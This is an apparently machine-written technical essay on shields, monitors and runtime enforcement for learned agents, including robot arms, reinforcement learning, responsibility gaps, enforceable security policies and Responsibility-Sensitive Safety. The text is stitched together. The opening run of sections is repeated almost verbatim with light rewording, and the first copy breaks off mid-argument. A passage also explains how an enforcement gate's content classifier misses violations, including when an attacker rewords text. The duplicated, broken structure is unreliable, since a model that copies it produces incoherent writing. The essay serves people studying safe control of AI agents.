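# Shielding and runtime enforcement for learned agents when design-time responsibility guarantees fail

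## What a shield is and why design-time responsibility checks fail for learned agents

A shield checks a learned agent's actions while the agent runs, and blocks or replaces any action that would violate a specification. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. Engineers apply shields to agents whose behaviour is learned through training rather than programmed, such as robot arms, drones and industrial controllers. The specification is usually narrow, such as no collisions or no overflow, and the agent is otherwise free to act. Designers use shields when they cannot determine before deployment how the agent will behave, or cannot show that someone would have been able to prevent each harm it might cause.

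*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) describes a shield for a robot arm working beside a person. A motion-tracking system measures the positions of the person's body parts, with known limits on error and delay. The learned agent proposes an action, such as reaching across the bench. The shield turns the action into a goal for the arm and plans a short trajectory that moves towards the goal for one time step and then brakes fully to a standstill. It then computes all the space the arm could occupy during that trajectory, and all the space the person could reach in the same time if each body part moved at up to a fixed top speed, for example 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, if the arm needs a quarter of a second to stop, the shield has to allow for a hand moving 40 centimetres.

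If the two regions do not meet, the arm moves as proposed. If they do, the shield works out whether the contact could clamp the person or would only push a body part that is free to move, because safe contact forces are up to 20 times higher in the second case. The shield then compares the arm's kinetic energy with the pain and injury threshold for that body part. If the energy is too high, the arm does not take the proposed step. Instead, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check, along the path it was already on, so that any contact stays below the threshold.

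The safety argument is an induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and it takes a new step only if a verified stop follows that step, so it always has a verified stop available. This holds whatever the agent proposes, provided the tracking error stays within its stated limit.

### Reinforcement learning and temporal logic

Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each transition. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a delivery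 drone that flies through a grid of cells. From one cell, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability p, and the wind carries it into a building with probability 1 − p.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training searches for a policy that maximises the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network defined by a large array of numerical weights. Designers can include a penalty for crashes in the reward, but this only discourages crashes and does not rule them out, and an agent that learns by trial and error has to take some bad actions during training.

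A shield needs a statement of what must not happen, exact enough for a machine to check. Linear temporal logic is a common language for it. Its formulas describe traces, the sequences of states and actions that runs of a system produce. To "and", "or" and "not" it adds a few operators about time: X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To spare the inlet valve, each setting has to last at least three seconds. With one time step per second, most of the specification reads:

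G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The last part requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that. Another clause applies the same rule to opening.

All of these are safety properties, meaning that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety property, because after any finite run the tank may still fill later. A shield also has to look ahead. In the tank example, up to 2 litres per second can flow in, and a valve once open must stay open for three seconds, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Designers compute such margins by treating control as a game against the environment.

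### The design-time responsibility check

Linear temporal logic describes what happens in a run. Responsibility also involves what could have happened, which logicians express in alternating-time temporal logic. Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the group of agents A has a strategy that enforces φ whatever the other agents do, as *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) explains.

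A design-time responsibility check uses this idea of ability to examine a system before deployment. The check is based on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The usual citation for the principle is a 1969 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, although the article constructs counterexamples to it. Computer scientists have still kept the principle and made it precise.

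Mohsen and Naumov (2026) give a recent version of this check in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. They model the system as a directed graph. Each node is either a decision point, controlled by at most one agent, or an end point, which may be harmful. An agent's strategy picks one outgoing edge at every node the agent controls. A strategy avoids harm from a given node if following it from there never leads to a harmful end point, whatever the other agents do. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if it had such a strategy at some node on the path that led there. The check passes when every path from a starting node to a harmful end point has at least one responsible agent. In the notation above, each such path must contain a node where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬harm is true for some single agent a.

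A harmful outcome for which no individual agent meets the chosen condition is a responsibility void, or responsibility gap. Two agents are enough to produce one. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss clemency for prisoners on death row in US states where a board and the governor must both agree to it:

| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
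|---|---|---|
| Board opposes | executed | executed |
| Board supports | executed | spared |

Suppose the board and the governor both refuse clemency, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have guaranteed a different result, because the other might still have refused. Having them decide in turn solves only part of the problem. If the board goes first and supports clemency, the governor can save the prisoner and is responsible for not doing so. If the board opposes clemency, the governor cannot overrule it, and the responsibility void remains.

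The same table describes two robot arms carrying a pane of glass. The pane survives only if both arms hold on, so neither can guarantee its survival. If it falls, there is a responsibility void even if only one arm let go. Many readers will find this odd, but under the definition an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other party did. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival notion, "seeing to it", under which the board and the governor would both be responsible because each took an action that made the death certain. Whether a system has a void therefore depends on which notion its designer adopts.

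Designers can sometimes remove a responsibility void by changing who controls what. In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, three factories on three lakes act in order, and each must dump a load of pollutant into one of its two neighbouring lakes. Two loads in one lake kill the fish there. If the first factory picks lake A and the second picks lake C, the third can reach only A and C, so fish die and nobody could have guaranteed otherwise. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always arrange its two loads around the first factory's choice, which removes the void. Mohsen and Naumov give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a reassignment if one exists. The algorithm can also look for a reassignment that makes at least k agents responsible for each harm.

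The algorithm takes the whole decision graph as input, which may be enormous in practice. A compact logical formula can describe the same system in far less space, but it makes the check harder. The check must establish that for every harmful outcome there is an agent with an action that prevents the harm for every reply of the agents who move later. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for the class Π₃, where the 3 refers to the three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". Nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. Tools for strategic reasoning keep improving, however. *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents the first implementation that checks the full language ATL*, in which a strategy may have to enforce any temporal formula, though its worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

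### Why the check fails for learned agents

Passing the check shows only that somebody could have avoided the harm, not that they would. That may be enough for a committee of people, since a member who ignores a safe option can expect blame and so has a reason to look for one. A trained network does whatever its weights produce, which may not be the safe option even when one is available.

Showing that an agent will avoid an outcome, and not only that it could, requires verifying its policy, which does not come in a form the check can use. In the graph model, a strategy is a list of choices, one per node, whereas a trained policy maps sensor readings, and often a memory of earlier readings, to actions. Such networks can be verified directly in some cases. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks systems of several neural agents with memory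 against full linear temporal logic, at up to ten times the speed of earlier methods. It also proves that no algorithm can settle every case once the specification contains an unbounded "always". Its methods require networks and environments that piecewise-linear constraints can describe or approximate, and it tests them on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Verification is further off for agents that run on large language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found no earlier work that applies this kind of verification to whether such agents keep to a negotiation protocol, and its own software checks individual messages at run time instead.

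A design-time responsibility check can also fail because its model of the world is inaccurate. In late 2022 and early 2023, learned agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency behind the programme, reported no major issues but did report some expected differences from the simulation results. Such differences can undermine a responsibility check in two ways. If an evasive move works in the model but fails in the air, the check can wrongly show that someone could have avoided the harm. The harm may also occur through a path that is missing from the graph.

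Shields share this weakness. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee holds relative to its model of the environment, but a shield needs a much less detailed model than a responsibility check does. The water-tank shield uses bounds on the inflow and outflow, and no information about how the heater's energy use varies with the water level, which is what the agent is meant to learn. A responsibility check needs a model of every agent, every choice open to each of them, and the order in which they act.

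Retraining is also a problem for design-time checks that prove something about an agent's policy, because the proof no longer applies once the policy changes. A check that lets each agent choose freely among its actions avoids this problem, as long as the actions and the environment stay the same. Policies can change quickly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that runs the cooling in several Google data centres. In nine months, its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and its efficiency gain rose from 12 per cent to about 30.

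The last difficulty seems to me the deepest in principle, and an experiment shows it most plainly.

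## What a shield is and why design-time responsibility checks fail for learned agents

A shield is a component that checks a learned agent's actions while the agent runs, and blocks or replaces any that would violate a specification. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. Engineers apply it to agents whose behaviour is trained rather than programmed, such as robot arms, drones and industrial controllers. The specification is usually narrow (no collision, no overflow), and the agent is otherwise free to act. Designers use shields when they cannot establish before deployment how the agent will behave, or cannot show that someone could have prevented each harm it might cause.

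*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield for a robot arm working beside a person. A motion-tracking system measures where the person's body parts are, with known limits on error and delay. The learned agent proposes an action, such as reaching across the bench. The shield turns the action into a goal for the arm and plans a short trajectory that moves towards the goal for one time step and then brakes to a standstill. It then computes all the space the arm could occupy during that trajectory, and all the space the person could reach in the same time if each body part moved at up to a fixed top speed, for example 1.6 metres per second. If the arm needs a quarter of a second to stop, the shield has to allow for a hand travelling 40 centimetres at that speed.

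If the two regions do not meet, the arm moves as proposed. If they do, the shield checks whether the contact could clamp the person or would only push a body part that is free to move, because safe contact forces are up to 20 times higher in the second case. It then compares the arm's kinetic energy with the pain and injury threshold for that body part. If the energy is too high, the shield replaces the proposed step with the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The arm brakes along the path it was already on so that any contact stays below the threshold.

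The safety argument is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and it takes a new step only if a verified stop follows that step, so it always has a verified stop available. This holds whatever the agent proposes, as long as the tracking error stays within its stated limit.

### Reinforcement learning and temporal logic

Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each such transition. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a delivery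 drone that flies through a grid of cells. From one cell, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability p, and the wind carries it into a building with probability 1 − p.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training searches for a policy that maximises the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy as a large array of numerical weights. Designers can include a penalty for crashes in the reward, which discourages crashes but does not rule them out. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to take some bad actions.

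A shield needs a statement of what must not happen, exact enough for a machine to check. Linear temporal logic is a common language for it. Its formulas describe traces, the sequences of states and actions that runs of a system produce. To "and", "or" and "not" it adds a few operators about time: X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To spare the inlet valve, each setting has to last at least three seconds. With one time step per second, most of the specification reads:

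G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The last part requires that if a valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A matching clause requires a valve that opens to stay open for the two steps after that.

All of these are safety properties, which means that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety property, because the tank may still fill after any finite run. The example also shows why a shield has to look ahead. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in, and an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Designers compute such margins by treating control as a game against the environment.

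### The design-time responsibility check

Linear temporal logic describes what happens in a run, but responsibility also involves what could have happened, and for that logicians use alternating-time temporal logic. Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the group of agents A has a strategy that enforces φ whatever the other agents do (*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, 2024).

A design-time responsibility check uses this idea of ability to examine a system before deployment. It is based on the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Researchers usually cite a 1969 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for this principle, though the article constructs counterexamples to it. Computer scientists have kept the principle despite these counterexamples and made it precise.

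Mohsen and Naumov (2026) give a recent version of this check in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. They model the system as a directed graph with decision nodes and end nodes. At most one agent controls each decision node, and some of the end nodes are harmful. An agent's strategy picks one outgoing edge at every node the agent controls. The strategy avoids harm from a given node if no path that follows it from there ends in harm, whatever the other agents do. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if it had such a strategy at some node on the path that led there. The check passes when every path from a starting node to a harmful end has at least one responsible agent. In the notation above, each such path must contain a node where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬harm is true for some single agent a.

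A harmful outcome for which no individual agent meets the chosen condition is a responsibility void, or responsibility gap. Two agents are enough to produce one. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss clemency for prisoners on death row in US states where a board and the governor must both agree to it:

| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
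|---|---|---|
| Board opposes | executed | executed |
| Board supports | executed | spared |

Suppose the board and the governor both refuse clemency, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have guaranteed clemency, because the other might still have refused. Taking turns only partly helps. If the board goes first and supports clemency, the governor can save the prisoner and is responsible for not doing so. If the board opposes clemency, the governor cannot overrule it, and the responsibility void remains.

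Two robot arms carrying a pane of glass fit the same table. The pane survives only if both hold on, so neither arm can guarantee its survival. If it falls, there is a void even when only one arm let go. This result, which many readers will find odd, follows from the definition, which requires a strategy that works whatever the other party does. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival notion, "seeing to it", under which the board and the governor could both count as responsible, because each took an action that made the death certain. Whether a system has a void depends on which notion its designer adopts.

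Designers can sometimes remove a responsibility void by changing who controls what. In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, three factories on three lakes act in order, and each must dump a load of pollutant into one of its two neighbouring lakes. Two loads in one lake kill the fish there. If the first factory picks lake A and the second picks lake C, the third can reach only A and C, so fish die and no factory could have guaranteed otherwise. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always put its two loads in the lakes the first factory didn't choose, which removes the void. Mohsen and Naumov give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a reassignment, if one exists, in which at least k agents are responsible for every harm. The reassignment needs only k agents, so with k = 1 the algorithm gives every decision to a single agent. This removes the void but helps little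 if that agent is unreliable.

The algorithm takes the whole decision graph as input, which may be enormous. A logical formula can describe the same system in far less space, but this makes the check harder. It has to establish that for every harmful outcome there is an agent with an action that prevents the harm for every reply by the agents who move later. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for the class Π₃, which allows three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". Nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. Tools for strategic reasoning are improving, and *ATL*AS* (2025) presents the first software to handle the full version of alternating-time logic, though the worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

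### Why the check fails for learned agents

Passing the check shows that a safe option exists, but not that the agent will take it. That may be enough for a committee of people, since members who expect blame for ignoring a safe option have a reason to look for one. But a trained network does whatever its weights produce, which may not be the safe option.

Showing that an agent will avoid an outcome, not just that it could, requires verifying its policy, and the design-time check cannot take a trained policy as input. The check uses a graph model in which a strategy lists one choice per node, whereas a trained policy maps sensor readings, and often a memory of earlier readings, to actions. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, directly verify systems of several neural agents with memory against full linear temporal logic, up to ten times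 faster than earlier methods. They also prove that no algorithm can settle every case when the specification is unbounded in time. Their methods require networks and environments that piecewise-linear constraints can describe or approximate, and they tested them on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Agents that run on large language models are further from being verified this way. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found no earlier work that applies this kind of verification to whether such agents follow a negotiation protocol, and its own software checks individual messages at run time.

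A design-time check can also fail because its model of the world is inaccurate. Learned agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency behind the programme, reported that the team met no major issues but found differences from the simulation results, as it had expected. Such differences can undermine a responsibility check in two ways. An evasive move that works in the model may fail in the air, in which case the check wrongly treats someone as having been able to avoid the harm. The harm may also come about through a path that the graph does not contain.

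Shields have this weakness too, because a shield's guarantee always holds relative to its model of the environment, as Könighofer and colleagues stress. But a shield can work with a much smaller model than a responsibility check, which needs every agent, every choice open to each of them, and the order in which they act. The shield for the water tank uses bounds on the inflow and outflow but no information about how the heater's energy use varies with the water level, which is what the agent has to learn.

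Retraining also makes any proof about the policy itself out of date, because the policy changes. A check that lets each agent choose freely among its actions is unaffected by new weights as long as the actions and the environment stay the same. Policies can change quickly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that controls cooling in several Google data centres. Within a year its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and over nine months its efficiency gain rose from 12 per cent to about 30.

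Finally, an agent may never learn a safe strategy even when one exists. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. The car's rewards rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, the car never crashed, so a safe strategy had been available from the start. Agents do sometimes learn to be safe without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues' unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions, but it had collisions while learning. For agents that observe only part of the state, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* reports that exploration is safe only with a shield.

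Under partial observation, an agent can also have a strategy for avoiding harm without knowing what it is. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates this with drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one. Bob has a strategy for avoiding the short straw, because one of his two choices avoids it, but he does not know which. Blaming him would be absurd, so researchers have added the condition that a responsible agent must know its strategy. A robot whose camera cannot tell a person from a coat on a hook is in Bob's position. A check that assumes full information would still count that robot as able to avoid the harm.

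### Monitors, shields, fallback controllers and enforcement layers

Engineers protect running systems with several kinds of component whose names are easy to mix up, and the Google cooling system contains something close to each. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system picks the actions that minimise energy use within a set of safety constraints and sends them to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints before anything changes.

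A monitor, such as Google's continuous watch for broken constraints, observes a run and reports violations but does not change actions. An enforcement layer is software that every action must pass through before reaching the equipment, and the local control system occupies that position. No action can bypass the check there, though the check itself can still be wrong. A fallback controller is simple and verified, and takes over when the agent's action is rejected. Google's on-site rules and heuristics come closest to this, and operators can switch to them at any time.

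A shield restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that the specification holds, now and later. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or overwrite an unsafe choice afterwards. It may sit inside an enforcement layer and use a fallback controller, as the robot arm's shield does when it brakes. Gamble and Gao's system is a shield only in a loose sense, because they describe checks against lists of constraints but no proof that a permitted action leaves a safe one available at the next step.

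### From Simplex to shielded reinforcement learning

The fallback controller came first. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation summarises it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem, so that the whole system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's, show a third part, a safety check with the switching logic. The X-62A aircraft has a similar protection. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the X-62A's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, and did not change when the aircraft received machine-learning models.

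Simplex switches the whole system over to another controller. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposes a lighter safeguard for hardware designs too complex to verify, a shield generated automatically from the specification. In its example, a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road must follow three rules: the roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. Earlier enforcement methods halted the program or delayed its actions until they were known to be safe. Traffic lights can't halt or wait, so the shield has to correct a bad output in the same time step. It also has to interfere as little as possible, because the original controller does many useful things that the three rules don't cover. The same shield works for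 any design with the same inputs and outputs, so it still works after a redesign. This is the most important property for learned agents, because their policy changes with every round of training.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning two years later. They added an abstract model of the environment because the harm from a steering command comes later and depends on the road, whereas two green lights are a visible fault in the output itself. Könighofer and colleagues note that Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related idea using a theorem prover, and that shielding moved from computer games to robotics and autonomous driving only recently. *X-Safe* (2026) masks unsafe actions of learned robot-arm policies and confirms its guarantees on real hardware, but those guarantees are probabilistic and cover surroundings that hardly move.

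The 2017 construction derives the shield from a game that the system wins whenever the environment departs from the designer's model of it. Harm in a situation the designer failed to model therefore doesn't formally count as a failure of the shield. So the first question about any shield is what its run-time guarantee depends on, and whether those conditions still hold when the shield is used. The second is who is responsible for harm the shield doesn't prevent. Naumov and Tao point out that "responsibility gap" has another common meaning, the case where the acting party lacks moral agency, as AI systems often do. Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now responsibility should probably pass to the owners and manufacturers of artificial agents. With a shield, the candidates also include the people who chose its specification, its model of the environment and its response to a rejected action.

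## Writing a specification that can be enforced

A shield enforces only what its specification states, which may not be what its designers meant. Take a rule against leaking information: an office agent must not send a message after it has read a file. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses this rule in working out what run-time checks can achieve in general. In linear temporal logic it reads:

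G(read → XG ¬send)

The formula forbids the agent from sending any message after the step in which it reads a file. This may be stricter than the person who wrote the English sentence intended, because it rules out a harmless reminder a year later and makes no exception for public files. Designers have to decide these points when they write the formula, or check that someone has decided them when a language model drafts it.

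### From a formula to an automaton

A shield sees a trace one step at a time. To check the formula as the trace grows, software translates it into an automaton, which consists of a set of states and a table of moves between them. Schneider's automaton for this rule has two states:

| Current state | Agent reads a file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | move to "file read" | stay | stay |
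| File read | stay | no move allowed | stay |

Suppose the agent sends a greeting, reads a file, adds up some figures and then tries to send the total. The greeting leaves the automaton in its starting state, "no file read". Reading the file moves it to "file read", and the addition leaves it there. The table has no move from "file read" for sending a message, so the enforcement mechanism stops the agent before the total goes out.

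The automaton stores one fact about the past, whether the agent has read a file, which is enough to check every later step. But a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values needs unlimited memory, though Schneider expects rules of practical interest to need little. Designers with several rules can build one automaton for each and run them side by side. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) does this inside an operating system's kernel, and the combined check fails as soon as any automaton detects a violation.

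### What halting can enforce

Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and can intervene only by halting the program. Such a mechanism has access only to the steps so far, so it has to judge each run without comparing it with other runs. It also has to reject a run as soon as the steps so far break the rule, even if later steps could satisfy it, because the program might stop before taking them. And it has to detect any violation after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so halting can enforce only safety properties.

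Not every safety property can be enforced. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since any violation shows up after ten seconds, but a mechanism can't enforce it by halting the program because the clock keeps running. If the rule allows ten program steps instead of ten seconds, the mechanism can enforce it by stopping the program at the ninth step.

Halting the software is almost never enough to keep a physical agent within its specification. A car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving when its software halts, so its shield must replace a rejected action with an acceptable one. Schneider notes that some safety properties allow no such replacement, because a run can reach a point from which every continuation breaks the rule. A mechanism that must keep the system running can therefore enforce fewer rules than one that may halt it.

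### Why "eventually" is harder than "never"

The rule G(pay → F confirm) requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. No finite trace violates it, because the confirmation may still come. In a similar example from Schneider, a customer pays a seller for a service. A halting mechanism can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

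*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies more powerful mechanisms. An edit automaton can halt a program, and can also suppress or insert actions. It can enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing both. If the program never issues the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment, so the rule still holds.

Theorists usually require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that every run it lets out satisfies the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run that already satisfies the rule passes unchanged. Neither condition limits how much the mechanism may alter a bad run, as *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) points out. A sound and transparent mechanism could respond to one forbidden message by discarding everything the agent does afterwards. Shield designers therefore also require the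 shield to interfere as little as possible, as Bloem and colleagues did for traffic lights. Limited memory also restricts which rules a mechanism can enforce. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states cannot enforce some rules that ordinary finite automata can recognise.

Holding actions back works only when a delay does no harm and the mechanism can still cancel the action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers software agents that send emails and move money, with a gate that must decide on each action before it takes effect. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties that its automaton can represent, provided its labels are correct. It cannot enforce the payment rule. If it allows a payment, it cannot recall the money when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks payments,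 it also stops those that would have been confirmed. Letting the gate substitute another action does not enable it to enforce any more rules. A robot's shield has the same limit, because a steering command delayed by two seconds is useless.

The usual remedy is a deadline. "A confirmation follows every payment within ten steps" is a safety property, and the kernel software described above handles rules of this form. But a mechanism can satisfy this rule by halting the program nine steps after the payment, which leaves the customer without a confirmation. To ensure that the confirmation arrives, the shield must be able to send it, or must refuse any payment it cannot be sure will be confirmed.

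### Why one trace cannot settle responsibility

The claim "someone could have prevented this" is about runs that did not happen. In the clemency example, suppose the board opposed clemency, the governor then refused it, and the prisoner died. The governor could have saved the prisoner if the board only gives advice, but not if both must agree to clemency. The trace is the same in both cases but the verdict on the governor differs, so the verdict cannot be derived from the trace alone. Schneider makes a similar argument about leaks between variables. Whether information flows from x to y in one run depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs, so no mechanism that judges runs one at a time can exactly enforce a ban on such leaks.

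A model of the system supplies the missing information. For each state, designers can compute whether some single agent has a strategy that avoids harm from there, and label the state "avoidable" if one does. The responsibility check of Mohsen and Naumov then becomes a rule about labelled traces:

¬harm W avoidable

Here W, "weak until", means that no harm occurs before the run reaches an avoidable state, though the run need not ever reach one. This is a safety property, so a shield can in principle enforce it. However, the labels are only as accurate as the model. A shield that removes some of the agents' actions changes what they can prevent, so the designers have to compute the labels for the shielded system.

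Even with correct labels, the rule is a poor target for a shield, because it permits any harm that somebody had a chance to stop. Forbidding the harm itself makes more sense. If no shield can guarantee that the harm won't occur, designers can define duties that a machine can check from current measurements, and assign fault to whoever breaks one.

### Labels and their errors

Formulas are written in terms of facts such as "send", while the agent's software handles network calls or camera images. The labelling function maps each raw observation to the facts that hold. Proofs about a shield usually assume the labels are correct, so a labelling error can make the agent unsafe even when the proof is valid.

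In the file example, Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. Suppose the agent can write to a shared folder, and another program emails the folder's contents to clients every evening. If the labelling function does not count writing to that folder as sending, the shield will allow the leak even though it enforces its formula correctly.

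Careful engineering can find such channels, but some labels depend on a judgement that software makes imperfectly. Ray gives the example of an assistant that must not transfer more than a set amount per day to any recipient, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal information to anyone off an approved list. Ordinary code can check the first two rules. The third needs a classifier that judges whether a text contains personal information, and such a classifier sometimes misses violations or raises false alarms. For a given miss rate there is a lowest possible false-alarm rate, and Ray shows that no combination of classifiers can beat it without more information.

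Small miss rates add up over many attempts. If a classifier misses one violating message in a hundred, and the misses are independent, an agent that attempts a hundred such messages has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The miss rate that designers measured in testing may also be lower than the rate in use. Ray notes that blocking a message changes what the agent tries next, so data from runs without the gate may not predict how the gate will perform. An attacker can also reword a text so that the classifier misjudges it.

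### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated cars, is the best-known specification that assigns fault through checkable duties. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They accept that no car can guarantee that it will avoid every crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the vehicles around it all close in. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash, and they base this standard on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose acts could harm others.

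RSS makes five common-sense rules precise. A driver must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on right of way when others fail to give it, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B)

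Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration, and b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve. B is the hardest braking to be expected from the front car. The formula describes the worst case within these limits, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates at a for time ρ and then brakes at only b.

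Take both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, all in metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds, by which time it is doing 21 metres per second, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is the difference, about 40.4 metres. It is sensitive to the braking limits:

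| Rear car's minimum braking (m/s²) | Front car's maximum braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| 4 | no limit | 65.4 |

If there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic and propose that regulators set the limits.

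When the gap falls below the safe distance, each driver has a duty, which RSS calls the proper response. The rear car may choose any acceleration up to a during the response time, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B. The cars cannot collide if both respond properly, and whoever failed to do so is responsible for any collision. The proof is an induction like the one for the robot arm. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the danger is over.

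The parameters therefore determine fault as well as distance. A driver 50 metres behind the other car has no duty to brake if b = 4, but if b = 3 the driver is already too close and must brake once the response time has passed. A front driver who brakes at 9 metres per second squared where the limit is 8 has broken a duty, even if the rear driver is the one who runs into someone.

The fifth rule again depends on what a driver could have done. To make this checkable, RSS uses a fixed and very simple model of the other car. It assumes that the car keeps its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, keeps braking until it stops. If a manoeuvre would avoid a collision under this assumption without breaking a duty to anyone else, the driver must make it. In reality the other driver may swerve or speed up, so a manoeuvre that satisfies the rule can still end in a crash.

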